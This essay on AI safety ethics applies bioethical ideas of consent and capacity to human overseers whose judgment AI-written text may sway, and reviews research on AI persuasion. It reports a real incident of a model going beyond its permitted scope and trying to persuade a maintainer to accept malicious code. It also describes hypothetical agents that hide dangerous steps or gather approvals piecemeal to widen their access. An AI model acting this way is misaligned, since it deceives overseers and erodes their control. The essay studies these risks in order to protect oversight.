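# Protecting human overseers from AI influence they cannot understand: what bioethics offers

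## Human overseers, AI influence and why consent may fail

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. AI companies depend on it when they train and release their systems, and some laws now require it. It works only if the overseers keep their own judgment. But much of what they judge is text the system wrote, and that text can influence them, meaning it can change their beliefs, wishes or decisions, for better or worse. If some of that influence works in ways they cannot understand, they could approve something they would otherwise have stopped, without noticing any difference.

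Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and in research on people, has dealt with a similar difficulty for much longer. Doctors treat newborns, people with advanced dementia and unconscious accident victims, none of whom can understand what the doctor is doing. Physicians, lawyers and philosophers have developed safeguards for such patients. It is not obvious that these safeguards would help someone who supervises an AI system. She is usually a competent, well-informed adult who could follow almost any explanation another person could give her. If she cannot understand the AI's influence on her, it is because that influence is beyond human understanding.

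### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person whose job is to judge, approve, correct or stop an AI system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) wrote the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* partly in response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns someone to the role, trains her, and expects her to monitor the system and intervene. They also distinguish layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone halts or overrides single outputs. In systemic oversight, someone looks at many outputs together and retrains or redesigns the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

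A company developing a chatbot pays raters to read two answers from an unfinished version and mark the better one. It then trains the next version towards the answers that raters prefer, which can reward answers that merely please. A single rating has almost no effect. But if something in the chatbot's style sways thousands of raters the same way, the company builds that influence into a product that millions of people use.

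Or take an engineer who works with an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent asks permission to change a live database and explains why the change is safe. The engineer has perhaps two minutes to decide, and the explanation comes from the same system whose action she has to judge.

A committee voting on whether to release a new model to the public has weeks rather than minutes to decide. Its members read test results and risk assessments. They may never talk to the model, though AI systems may well have helped run the tests and write the summaries.

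Gaube and colleagues note that intervening requires enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to carry it out. Influence affects the understanding and can leave the control intact, as when an agent talks an engineer out of pressing a working stop button.

Something close to the engineer's case has already happened. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes an incident from summer 2026 in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). A model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond its permitted scope and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer was not overseeing the model, but the model needed the maintainer's approval.

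Overseers can also adopt an AI system's view without any attempt to persuade them. In the experiment behind *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people searched generative AI systems for failures, some of them with an AI tool that flagged suspect answers and estimated how serious each one was. On the flagged answers, the auditors recorded the same type of failure as the tool in 264 of 275 cases, and the same severity in 222. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical risk with the tool and 14% without it. The tool may have helped them find worse failures, or they may have picked up its tendency to rate failures as severe. The agreement rates are consistent with both explanations, and an auditor probably could not have told which applied to her.

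### Informed consent and what replaces it

Informed consent is a standard test in medicine for whether a doctor may do something risky to a patient. It requires that the patient be capable of deciding, have the relevant information, understand it, and agree voluntarily. If any of these elements is missing, the consent is not valid.

Suppose a surgeon proposes a heart operation. The patient needs decision-making capacity, which is the ability to make this particular decision for herself. Clinicians usually test it by looking at her understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice. The surgeon owes her disclosure of what the operation involves, its risks and likely benefits, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. She has to understand what she hears, so a signature on a form she could not follow has little moral weight. Her choice has to be voluntary, free of threats and manipulation.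 She also has to say yes, and she can change her mind before the operation.

A patient can validly consent to a treatment without understanding how it works, if its effects are familiar. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for well over a century without a settled account of how the drugs produce unconsciousness, and their patients' consent was still valid because everyone knew what the drugs did and roughly how often they did harm. So why should an overseer need to know how an AI system's words work on her?

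The comparison with anaesthesia fails in two ways. First, anaesthetists have a long record of anaesthetics' effects, but nobody has a comparable record for AI influence on overseers. Second, and more seriously, a patient considers the anaesthetic before it affects her, whereas an overseer halfway through a conversation has to assess the AI's influence using judgment that the conversation has already begun to change. Consenting beforehand would avoid part of this problem, but the overseer would be consenting to something she had not yet seen.

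When a patient cannot consent, clinicians and families usually follow a fixed order. They first look for an advance directive, the instructions she left while she could still decide. If there is none, or it does not cover the case, a surrogate (a person with the authority to decide for her) tries to decide as she would have if able, which bioethicists call substituted judgment. If nobody knows her values well enough for that, or she is a newborn and has none yet, the surrogate chooses what is best for her, which is called the best-interests standard. Each step relies less on the patient's own wishes. Legal systems differ in how strictly they follow the order.

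### Three ways the means can exceed understanding

The means of an influence do not always predict its effect, and researchers can measure the two separately. In the nine studies of *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind counted how often a model used manipulative cues with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They separately measured how far those people's beliefs and behaviour shifted compared with people who had only read static information cards. Similarly, an overseer's employer could detect an effect without knowing its cause, such as engineers approving 95% of an agent's requests where they used to approve 80%.

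"She cannot follow how it works on her" covers at least three situations, and the differences matter because they call for different remedies.

In cases of **concealment**, the means of influence are simple, but someone hides them. For example, an agent leaves the dangerous step out of its summary, or a chatbot claims expertise it does not have. The overseer would understand at once if told, so her consent fails for lack of disclosure.

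**Volume and speed.** The agent supports its request with forty factual statements, and the overseer has two minutes. She could check any one of the statements, but she can't check them all in time. Her understanding fails even though disclosure is complete and, if anything, excessive. More time, more colleagues or a shorter message would help.

Suppose certain sentences make people more likely to approve, and even the best psychologists, given unlimited time, cannot explain why. Nobody could then disclose the mechanism to the overseer. At most, someone could warn her about the effect.

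None of these is manipulation in itself, though philosophers dispute how to define manipulation. A brilliant lecturer can also say things her students can't follow. But of these, only a mechanism that cannot be explained puts a competent adult in a position like that of a patient with advanced dementia, who would not understand however much anyone explained.

### Too much to check: AI against expert persuaders

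The evidence on volume and speed is good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for a set position, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a machine. The human partners included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and 19 professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts had time to prepare and could win cash bonuses of £1,000.

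The AI models were more persuasive than all of them. A conversation with an AI moved people about 14 points towards the position it argued for, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. The elite debaters moved people 6 points less than the AI did, and the canvassers 5.9 points less.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap between elite debaters and the AI that had beaten them, both by helping the debaters and by constraining the AI. They gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own record, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They also ran a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed.

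| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |

The coached experts could match an AI if it wrote as little and as slowly as they did. This restriction removed the AI's advantage over skilled humans, but the AI still moved people by about 10 points.

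The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across thirteen groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the group was. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Participants could not tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

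That is quite a pure case of influence by volume, because all the claims were on the screen and most people could have checked any one of them. An engineer who answers for a database might read more sceptically than these paid survey participants, who had no duty to check anything and no tools for it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test people whose job is to check. They also list as limits that the partners were strangers and that everything happened in text.

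Their fourth experiment tested behaviour. People talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, written for the research organisation Forethought, cautions that results from such small sums may not generalise to real donations. That seems right, but the experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends to actions as well as stated opinions.

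The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. On donations, neither effect was detectable. This is reassuring for anyone worried about elections, but it hardly matters for the engineer, because she approves within minutes of reading the agent's case and the agent acts straight away.

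### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

The evidence on concealment is more mixed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue in passing against each person's view on universal basic income when the subject came up naturally, at most once per session. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, but one of them also had an openly persuasive conversation at the end.

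Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been a ballot measure, the covert argument would have produced a shift of 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation a shift of 21 points.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom raised basic income. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. The covert arguments were also weak, since each was only a couple of sentences in a chat about something else. The estimated effect on people who did receive one was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings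 were no more persuaded than the rest. Nor did the arguments stay hidden, as people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

A smaller experiment within the same study suggests that hidden persuasion could still affect overseers. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to be balanced or to present social media favourably. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Unlike in the larger experiment, participants had to talk about the subject. Raters and engineers are in a similar position because their work requires them to read what the system writes about the subject at hand.

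In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen (2025) reported that AI systems were better than humans at deceiving people. Linch recounts a covert experiment that researchers in Zurich ran on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Accounts run by the model GPT-4o, posing as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim among others, seem to have done better at changing minds than 98% of the forum's users. These readers were an easy audience because they had asked for counterarguments, but they had not asked to hear them from invented people.

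Disclosing AI influence may protect people less than one would hope. The people in Velez and colleagues' open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it persuaded them anyway. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which every participant debated a matter of opinion with a language model, but the researchers told half of them that it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in arguing with it. An overseer always knows that she is dealing with an AI system, and on this evidence that knowledge could make her easier to persuade.

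### Why the effects are hard to find in the world

Sceptics make a strong point that if AI systems persuade better than professionals, somebody should have noticed by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found very little of it in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements but did not think the advertisements had worked well. One campaign that sent out chatbots by text message got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience. Tadepalli also argues that Republicans, who did about 90% of the AI advertising, should have beaten their polls, but they did worse. The other evidence is hard to dismiss, but this last argument is weak, because polls miss for many reasons and advertisements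 don't show how well AI persuades in conversation.

Linch reaches a similar view, placing current AI persuasion, broadly defined, between the median person and the median professional, and giving more weight to the lack of observed real-world effects than to the experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, offers an explanation that fits Velez and colleagues' data well, which is that persuading people is easy but getting their attention is hard.

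But an overseer is paid to attend to the agent, so she does not ignore it as a voter might ignore a canvasser or a text message. Inattention, which best explains the absence of AI persuasion in elections, therefore gives her little protection. She has other advantages over a voter in an experiment, such as expertise, colleagues, and logs to compare with the agent's account. Her belief about whether a command deletes a database may also be much harder to shift than a lukewarm opinion on basic income. The persuasion experiments do not settle that, since the participants were members of the public.

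The sceptics also make a point about persuasion. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to get round that scrutiny. Giving true reasons is also what an agent ought to do when it asks for permission. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) thinks that most real persuasion works this way, because the easiest way to convince someone that an action is in her interest is to find one that is. His model is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, gave senators the places they wanted, and gained power from the favours they owed him.

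Binder does not find this comforting. Each senator gained from his own deal, but together they made a man whom many of them distrusted more powerful. An agent could likewise win a hundred approvals, each with an honest and sufficient explanation, and end up with more access than any engineer would have granted at once. Each consent would be informed, but the elements of consent do not address the total access granted.

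### Influence that nobody can explain

The remaining possibility is a mechanism that humans cannot explain, and there is so far no good evidence for one. If AI systems already used such a mechanism, they would probably persuade better than their visible methods can account for. Hackenburg and colleagues' data allow a rough check. After they adjusted for the number of factual claims in a conversation, the difference between AI and human persuaders shrank to about a point either way, which was indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a small unexplained AI advantage of up to about 3 points, but the number of claims accounts for nearly all of the difference. Human debaters also persuaded more when they made more claims. This explanation is shallow for both, because nobody knows why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, one of them might happen to convince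 the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI influence is well within the human range today, could go far beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon. Even if this forecast is right, it is only about how strong AI influence will be, and influence can be strong without being hard to understand. The AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments beat world-class debaters by a method that anyone can describe.

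AI influence may also be hard to explain because developers can reward a model for every mind it changes, and such training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone understands why. Simon reports that in an earlier AISI study, additional training for persuasion made models more persuasive than making them bigger did. AISI is withholding most of the conversations from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, partly because someone could use transcripts marked with their persuasive effect to train a better persuader. However, people may not have hidden weaknesses for such training to find. In the earlier study, tailoring messages to each person's attitudes and background, where one might have expected to find such weaknesses, did not add much.

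For now, overseers face more claims than they can check and, at times, deception that someone could in principle expose. More time, better tools or an honest informant would help with both problems. If AI influence that no one can explain arrives, the most anyone could show an overseer is a record of how it affected earlier readers.

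## Decision-making capacity, and whether overseers lack it

Before anyone may decide for a patient, somebody has to judge that she can't decide for herself, and most of medicine's safeguards start from that judgment. By the standard tests, an overseer under an AI system's influence would count as able to decide, and it would be bad for oversight if she didn't. Her situation still resembles a patient's in some ways, which the tests help to identify.

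### The four abilities

Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, derived four skills from the legal standards for competence: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and handling information rationally. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, gave clinicians a table of these skills with ways to assess each. Most writers use "competence" and "capacity" interchangeably.

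Communicating a choice is the simplest of the four abilities. Some stroke patients follow everything around them but lack this ability because they cannot even blink an answer. Understanding means grasping the facts, and appreciation means believing that they apply to oneself. Hawkins and Charland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, describe an elderly woman with dementia and gangrenous feet. She could repeat the surgeons' view that she might die without an amputation, but she kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. Reasoning usually means weighing risks against benefits. Writers tend to leave the standard for reasoning vague because a demanding one could disqualify most people.

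Clinicians assess capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may be able to decide about going home but not about whether to prolong her life, and a drug that confuses her at noon may have worn off by four. Clinicians judge that a patient either has capacity or lacks it, even though the underlying abilities come in degrees, because someone has to have the final say. Neither a diagnosis nor an odd choice is enough to prove incapacity. The law in many countries presumes that adults have capacity, and bioethicists would reject any theory on which most ordinary adults usually lacked it. This counts against calling overseers incapable, since a test that failed engineers for being persuadable would fail nearly everybody.

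Incapacity is still common among patients. Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, cite a meta-analysis that found it in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients, 44% of nursing home residents and 68% of patients with learning disabilities.

The four abilities also leave out where a patient's values come from. Hawkins and Charland describe a study in which ten young women with anorexia scored about as well as healthy people on the most widely used test of the four abilities. Yet most of them meant to keep losing weight, and they told the interviewers that being thin mattered more to them than family, education or life. Some critics conclude that the illness had produced these values, and that the test missed this because it examines only how a patient reasons from her values.

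An overseer could pass the test in the same way. She can state the agent's proposed action, accept that it concerns her own database, weigh the risks and say yes. Months of working with the agent could make her value caution less without impairing any of these four abilities. One proposed addition to the test is to ask whether a patient's values are her own and whether the troubling ones appeared with her illness. An employer could similarly compare an engineer's decisions before and after she began working with the agent. This would show whether her decisions had changed, but not whether they had become worse.

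### Raising the bar with the risk

Fogal and Schwan invented two patients to show what is wrong with the usual approach. Hansel is 40, has a history of paranoia and mania, and has an infected toe that has already caused sepsis. His doctors want to amputate it. He refuses, partly because his paranoia makes him distrust them and partly because he doesn't want anyone cutting off his toe. Gretel has the same infection, the same mental abilities and the same reasons for refusing. But another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill Hansel, while doctors could treat one in Gretel. Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should overrule Hansel's refusal but respect Gretel's.

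Many clinicians reach that result by requiring more ability when more is at stake. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* described a woman with anorexia who also had trouble swallowing. An earlier assessor had found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than everyone had thought, the psychiatrist found that she had capacity, even though the risk of choking had no bearing on how well she could reason.

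Bioethicists are split on this sliding scale. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications and found 22 in favour, mostly on the grounds that the approach is intuitive and practical. Opponents worry mainly about paternalism, meaning overriding someone's wishes for her own good. They also point out that stakes do not change abilities. For example, a cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is equally skilled whether she is making breakfast or taking an entrance exam for chef school.

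The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that the scale could make a patient competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, thinks this objection only half succeeds. Competence gives a patient the authority to choose, so if she can't validly refuse, she can't validly accept either. But a dangerous option can still raise the level of competence required for the whole choice. Den Hartogh's own objection is that the scale disguises paternalism as measurement. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, defends the scale as a protection against paternalism, since anyone who meets the standard for a given risk earns a right to be left alone.

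Fogal and Schwan would drop the concept of capacity. They argue that the stakes don't directly affect how far a decision is the patient's own, so a threshold that moves with the stakes doesn't measure autonomy. When doctors overrule Hansel, they override a decision just as autonomous as Gretel's, and saying that he "lacks capacity" conceals this. A finding of incapacity also can't justify taking the decision away from him, because the assessor has already weighed his autonomy against his welfare to reach that finding. A fixed threshold doesn't help, since it would treat Hansel and Gretel alike. Fogal and Schwan want a validated measure of degrees of autonomy alone, which doctors would then weigh openly against the patient's welfare and other considerations.

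Fogal and Schwan's view seems right ethically, but they leave the law aside, and it is less clear that clinicians on busy wards would reason better without a familiar yes-or-no question. Still, it is useful to separate how good an overseer's judgment is from whether she keeps her authority.

### The Mental Capacity Act

The law in England and Wales is more specific. Under section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. An unwise decision alone does not show that she is unable to decide. If she does lack capacity, people must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

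Section 2 defines a person as lacking capacity in relation to a matter if she cannot decide it for herself at the time because of an impaired mind or brain, or a "disturbance" in how it works. The impairment or disturbance can be temporary. Nobody may infer incapacity merely from her age or appearance, or from unjustified assumptions about her condition or behaviour. In court, the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. Powers under the Act generally do not extend to children under 16.

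Section 3 explains what being unable to decide means. She must be unable to do at least one of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it, though a short time may be enough
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate her decision by any means

A person counts as understanding if she can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. Some researchers treat this standard as a rewording of the four-abilities test, with "using" standing for appreciation and "weighing" for reasoning, but Hawkins and Charland report no consensus on this.

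An engineer whose agent wants to change a live database would probably pass the test in section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, because she knows what the command does and what could go wrong. If the agent gives her forty claims and two minutes, she may be unable to weigh them. She would still not lack capacity under the Act, because an impairment of mind or brain has to cause the inability, and a short deadline is not an impairment. The Act's explanatory notes call this requirement the "diagnostic test" and give psychiatric illness, learning disability, dementia, brain damage and a toxic confusional state as examples of impairment.

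AI influence itself is probably not a "disturbance" under the Act. The Act covers temporary disturbances with outside causes, such as a toxic confusional state. But a toxin stops the brain working properly, whereas someone who accepts forty plausible claims she had no time to check is still reasoning in the ordinary way. A court that called this a disturbance would have trouble explaining why a jury persuaded by a good barrister did not have one. If long conversations with an AI system made an overseer delusional, she might well qualify, because she would then have a recognisable disorder, though one with an unusual cause.

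### Five people who do not understand

| Person | What she cannot understand | Why | Who can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Anything about her treatment | She has not developed the abilities | Doctors and parents |
| Patient with advanced dementia | Most or all of it | Disease has damaged the abilities | Doctors and family |
| Anaesthetised patient | Anything, for a few hours | A drug has suspended the abilities | The surgical team, and she herself before and after |
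| Competent patient offered a treatment nobody can explain | How the treatment works | Science has not found out | Nobody, though doctors may know its effects |
| Overseer facing AI influence nobody can explain | How the AI system's words work on her | The means exceed human understanding | Perhaps nobody |

An infant or a patient with dementia would have the same difficulty with any doctor, but an overseer's difficulty depends on who is influencing her. If a salesman tries to hurry her into a contract, she can probably see what he is doing, and if she can't, a friend can tell her. When an AI system influences her, she and her friend may both be unable to see how, even though her own abilities haven't changed. If the difficulty comes from the amount the system says, it can be reduced by slowing the system down, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their experiment, whereas a patient's dementia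 doesn't improve when the doctor says less.

Her difficulty is also limited to the means. She knows what a database is, what deleting one would do and what her employer wants, and she can check tomorrow whether the records are still there. She is therefore most like the competent patient, except that the AI system influences the judgment she would need to notice a problem.

An overseer is a little like an anaesthetised patient, who can't monitor the operation but can make arrangements beforehand and inspect the result. However, an overseer may never find out that an AI influenced her, whereas a patient waking from surgery knows she was anaesthetised.

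### The argument from analogy

The case for borrowing from bioethics can be set out in steps:

1. Some patients cannot understand what others do to them, so they cannot validly consent to it.
2. Other people therefore owe them protection that does not depend on their consent.
3. Overseers cannot understand how a sufficiently capable AI system influences them.
4. The inability to understand is what makes protection necessary, whatever causes it.
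5. So overseers need protection that does not depend on their consent, and medicine's safeguards are a good place to look for it.

Hardly anyone would deny the claims about patients, but those claims need one qualification. A patient's wishes still matter after the patient loses the authority to decide. Hawkins and Charland cite the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who argues that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still value things, and that carers should help them pursue what they value now.

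The claim about overseers is harder to assess. In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person they have a great deal of control over. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different settings. She can ask the child what he wants, but the way she set up the afternoon has already shaped his answer. She may mean well and still produce, even by accident, any sign of consent she might look for. Kumar adds that a single agreement at the start is not enough, because the child also needs room to change his mind and to realise things later.

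A company that wanted to know whether its overseers approve freely would face the same problem. It could ask them whether they felt pressured, or whether they would approve again. But a system that can influence their approvals might also influence those answers, even if no one designed it to.

Kumar's babysitter, though, has almost every advantage over the child. Kumar lists several forms of power: physical force and resources, the support of others, intelligence, speed, and knowledge. An AI system may have the last three. The overseer usually has the first two, since she can shut the system down and has an organisation's support, whereas a child can't dismiss his babysitter. Kumar suspects that the only real solution may be to remove differences of power as far as possible and make decisions jointly. The overseer's employer can do some of that by giving her more time, more colleagues and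 better access to the logs.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer describes a much wider gulf. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, as the ants themselves would judge it, and writes seven short memoirs by such humans. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and spear them, and no one could explain the farms to an ant. In another, the humans may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise do somewhat better. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse.

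In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences rules on what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council has decided that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would have to be a different sort of creature.

These ants are worse off than the overseer in the table. They cannot grasp the options, so even an honest account of what the humans did would mean nothing to them. If AI systems were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, overseers could no longer judge effects either, and the comparison with advanced dementia would be much closer. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind. One example is a system that is far beyond people in some respects, such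 as speed, scale or engineering, but inferior in others. He finds this more realistic than AI that ends up only slightly ahead of people in every respect.

It also fits the present evidence better than the comparison with ants does. So far, the evidence shows influence that someone hides or that is too voluminous to check, and help could fix both problems. The strong claim that overseers cannot understand AI influence is therefore a forecast. It is reasonable to prepare for that possibility, but not to argue as if it were already true.

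The cause of an inability largely doesn't matter to whether someone needs protection, but it matters a great deal to who can provide it. An unconscious man needs someone to look after him whether a drug or a fall knocked him out. A patient's dementia doesn't impair her doctors or children, so they can still help her. But if an influence on an overseer exceeds human understanding, no person who might protect her can understand it either.

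The case for protecting an overseer is stronger than the case for protecting a patient in one respect. A competent patient can refuse protection because the body and the risk are hers, but an engineer who is willing to let an agent influence her can't accept the risk on behalf of everyone whose records are in the database.

### The danger of calling overseers incapable

Campaigners for stronger safeguards could undermine human oversight by claiming that overseers lack capacity where AI influence is concerned. In medicine, a finding of incapacity passes the decision to someone else. If the engineer lacks capacity to approve the agent's request, so do her colleagues and managers, who have the same limits. The only candidate without those limits might be another AI system, and giving it the decision would end human oversight. The finding would also create a perverse incentive, because the more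 persuasive a system became, the stronger the case would be for taking decisions away from people.

den Hartogh's point about Wicclair makes this worse. If an overseer is not competent to approve, she is not competent to refuse. Yet oversight depends on refusals that stand even when the overseer can't defend them. As den Hartogh explains, to have authority is to have one's decision count whatever its content, including when others think it mistaken. An agent that stops only when it finds the engineer's reasons convincing isn't under her control.

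He also defends presuming competence on moral grounds, arguing that people can treat each other as equals only on that basis. This argument applies less directly to overseers, because their authority comes with a job and isn't a right over their own lives. An employer can require two signatures for changes to a live database without insulting anyone. It can also follow Fogal and Schwan's separation, accepting that a long exchange with an agent may weaken an engineer's judgment but still leaving her in charge. It might ask for a second opinion before her approval takes effect but let her refusal take effect at once.

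This would reverse a habit den Hartogh notes in medicine, where doctors commonly assume that a patient who agrees with them is competent and investigate the competence of one who refuses. For an overseer, agreement usually needs more scrutiny than refusal. But an AI system might gain from a refusal if the engineer were deciding whether to install a tool that monitors the system.

### What a protector needs

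Suppose care home staff propose to sedate a woman with advanced dementia in the evenings, and her daughter has the legal authority to decide. The daughter can protect her mother only if several conditions are met, and the easiest way to identify them is to imagine each one missing.

The daughter's authority is of little use if she can't tell a good night's sleep from a dangerous stupor. She doesn't need to know how the sedative works, but she or someone she trusts has to be able to **tell harmful effects from good ones**. She also has to be **independent of the influencer**, because if she manages the home and saves on night staff whenever the residents are asleep, she may be tempted to see a stupor as good sleep. She has to be **out of the influencer's reach**, because she will notice very little if the staff are secretly giving her the sedative too. Finally, she has to be **able to stop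 the influencer**, because if the home can ignore her, she can only watch.

In medicine, a clinician or guardian usually understands what the patient does not. When the clinician can't explain a treatment either, she can consult a record of how it affected earlier patients. Someone protecting overseers from AI influence may have only such a record, and it would be difficult to interpret. The protector can't aim to block all influence, because persuasion by AI could leave people better informed, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, although the accuracy of the models in their study varied widely. She also can't count an influence as bad just because she dislikes the resulting decision. Hawkins and Charland describe the same problem with emotions, which can improve or spoil a patient's decision. Nobody has a principled way to tell which has happened without relying on an opinion of the decision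 itself.

Independence is difficult for a different reason. The people who build and deploy a model are well placed to correct it if it misleads its overseers, but they may also profit when overseers approve it. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on these people if audiences can't screen out false claims.

Medicine rarely has to shield the protector from the influence that impairs the patient, because a drug in the mother's bloodstream doesn't affect her daughter's thinking. The care home's staff may pressure the daughter, but she and her friends can recognise how they do it. AI influences overseers through text, and the obvious way to check a text is to read it, so a second engineer who reviews the agent's case for changing the database is exposed to much the same influence as the first.

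Stopping an influence is also harder than stopping a drug. The daughter can refuse tomorrow's dose, and today's will wear off, but the engineer can't unread the agent's argument, and the change to the database may follow within seconds of her approval. To help, a protector would have to step in before she reads the argument, or at least before her approval takes effect.

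## Support for understanding

The least intrusive way to protect someone who struggles with a decision is to help her make it. Disability law has taken this idea furthest with supported decision-making, which some advocates want to replace guardianship entirely. AI researchers have a similar idea for overseers, in which one AI system helps a person judge another system's work. In both cases, the helper can also influence the decision.

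### Deciding with help

Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome, lived under guardianship in Virginia. By her account, she had to live in a group home, where she lost her phone and laptop and had no contact with her friends. In 2013 she won a court case that let her make her own decisions with support, and she moved in with her friends. A supporter might explain a tenancy agreement to someone in plain words, go with them to the bank, or tell a doctor what that person usually means by a gesture. In British Columbia, people can name trusted helpers in a legal agreement. In Sweden, a court can appoint a mentor, and the person can end the arrangement at any time.

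The main legal source is Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force since 2008. It gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others, meaning that their decisions count in law, and obliges states to provide the support they may need to use that capacity. Donnelly (2016) recounts in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* that the drafters could not agree on whether anyone may ever decide for someone else and deliberately left the question out.

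In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention answered it in General Comment No. 1. The committee rejected tests of decision-making capacity as a reason to treat people differently, and it told states to abolish substitute decision-making. It meant systems that remove a person's legal capacity, even for one decision, let others appoint a decision-maker against her will, and base decisions on her supposed "objective" best interests. When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". For an unconscious man, they would ask what his life suggests he would want, which looks much like substituted judgment.

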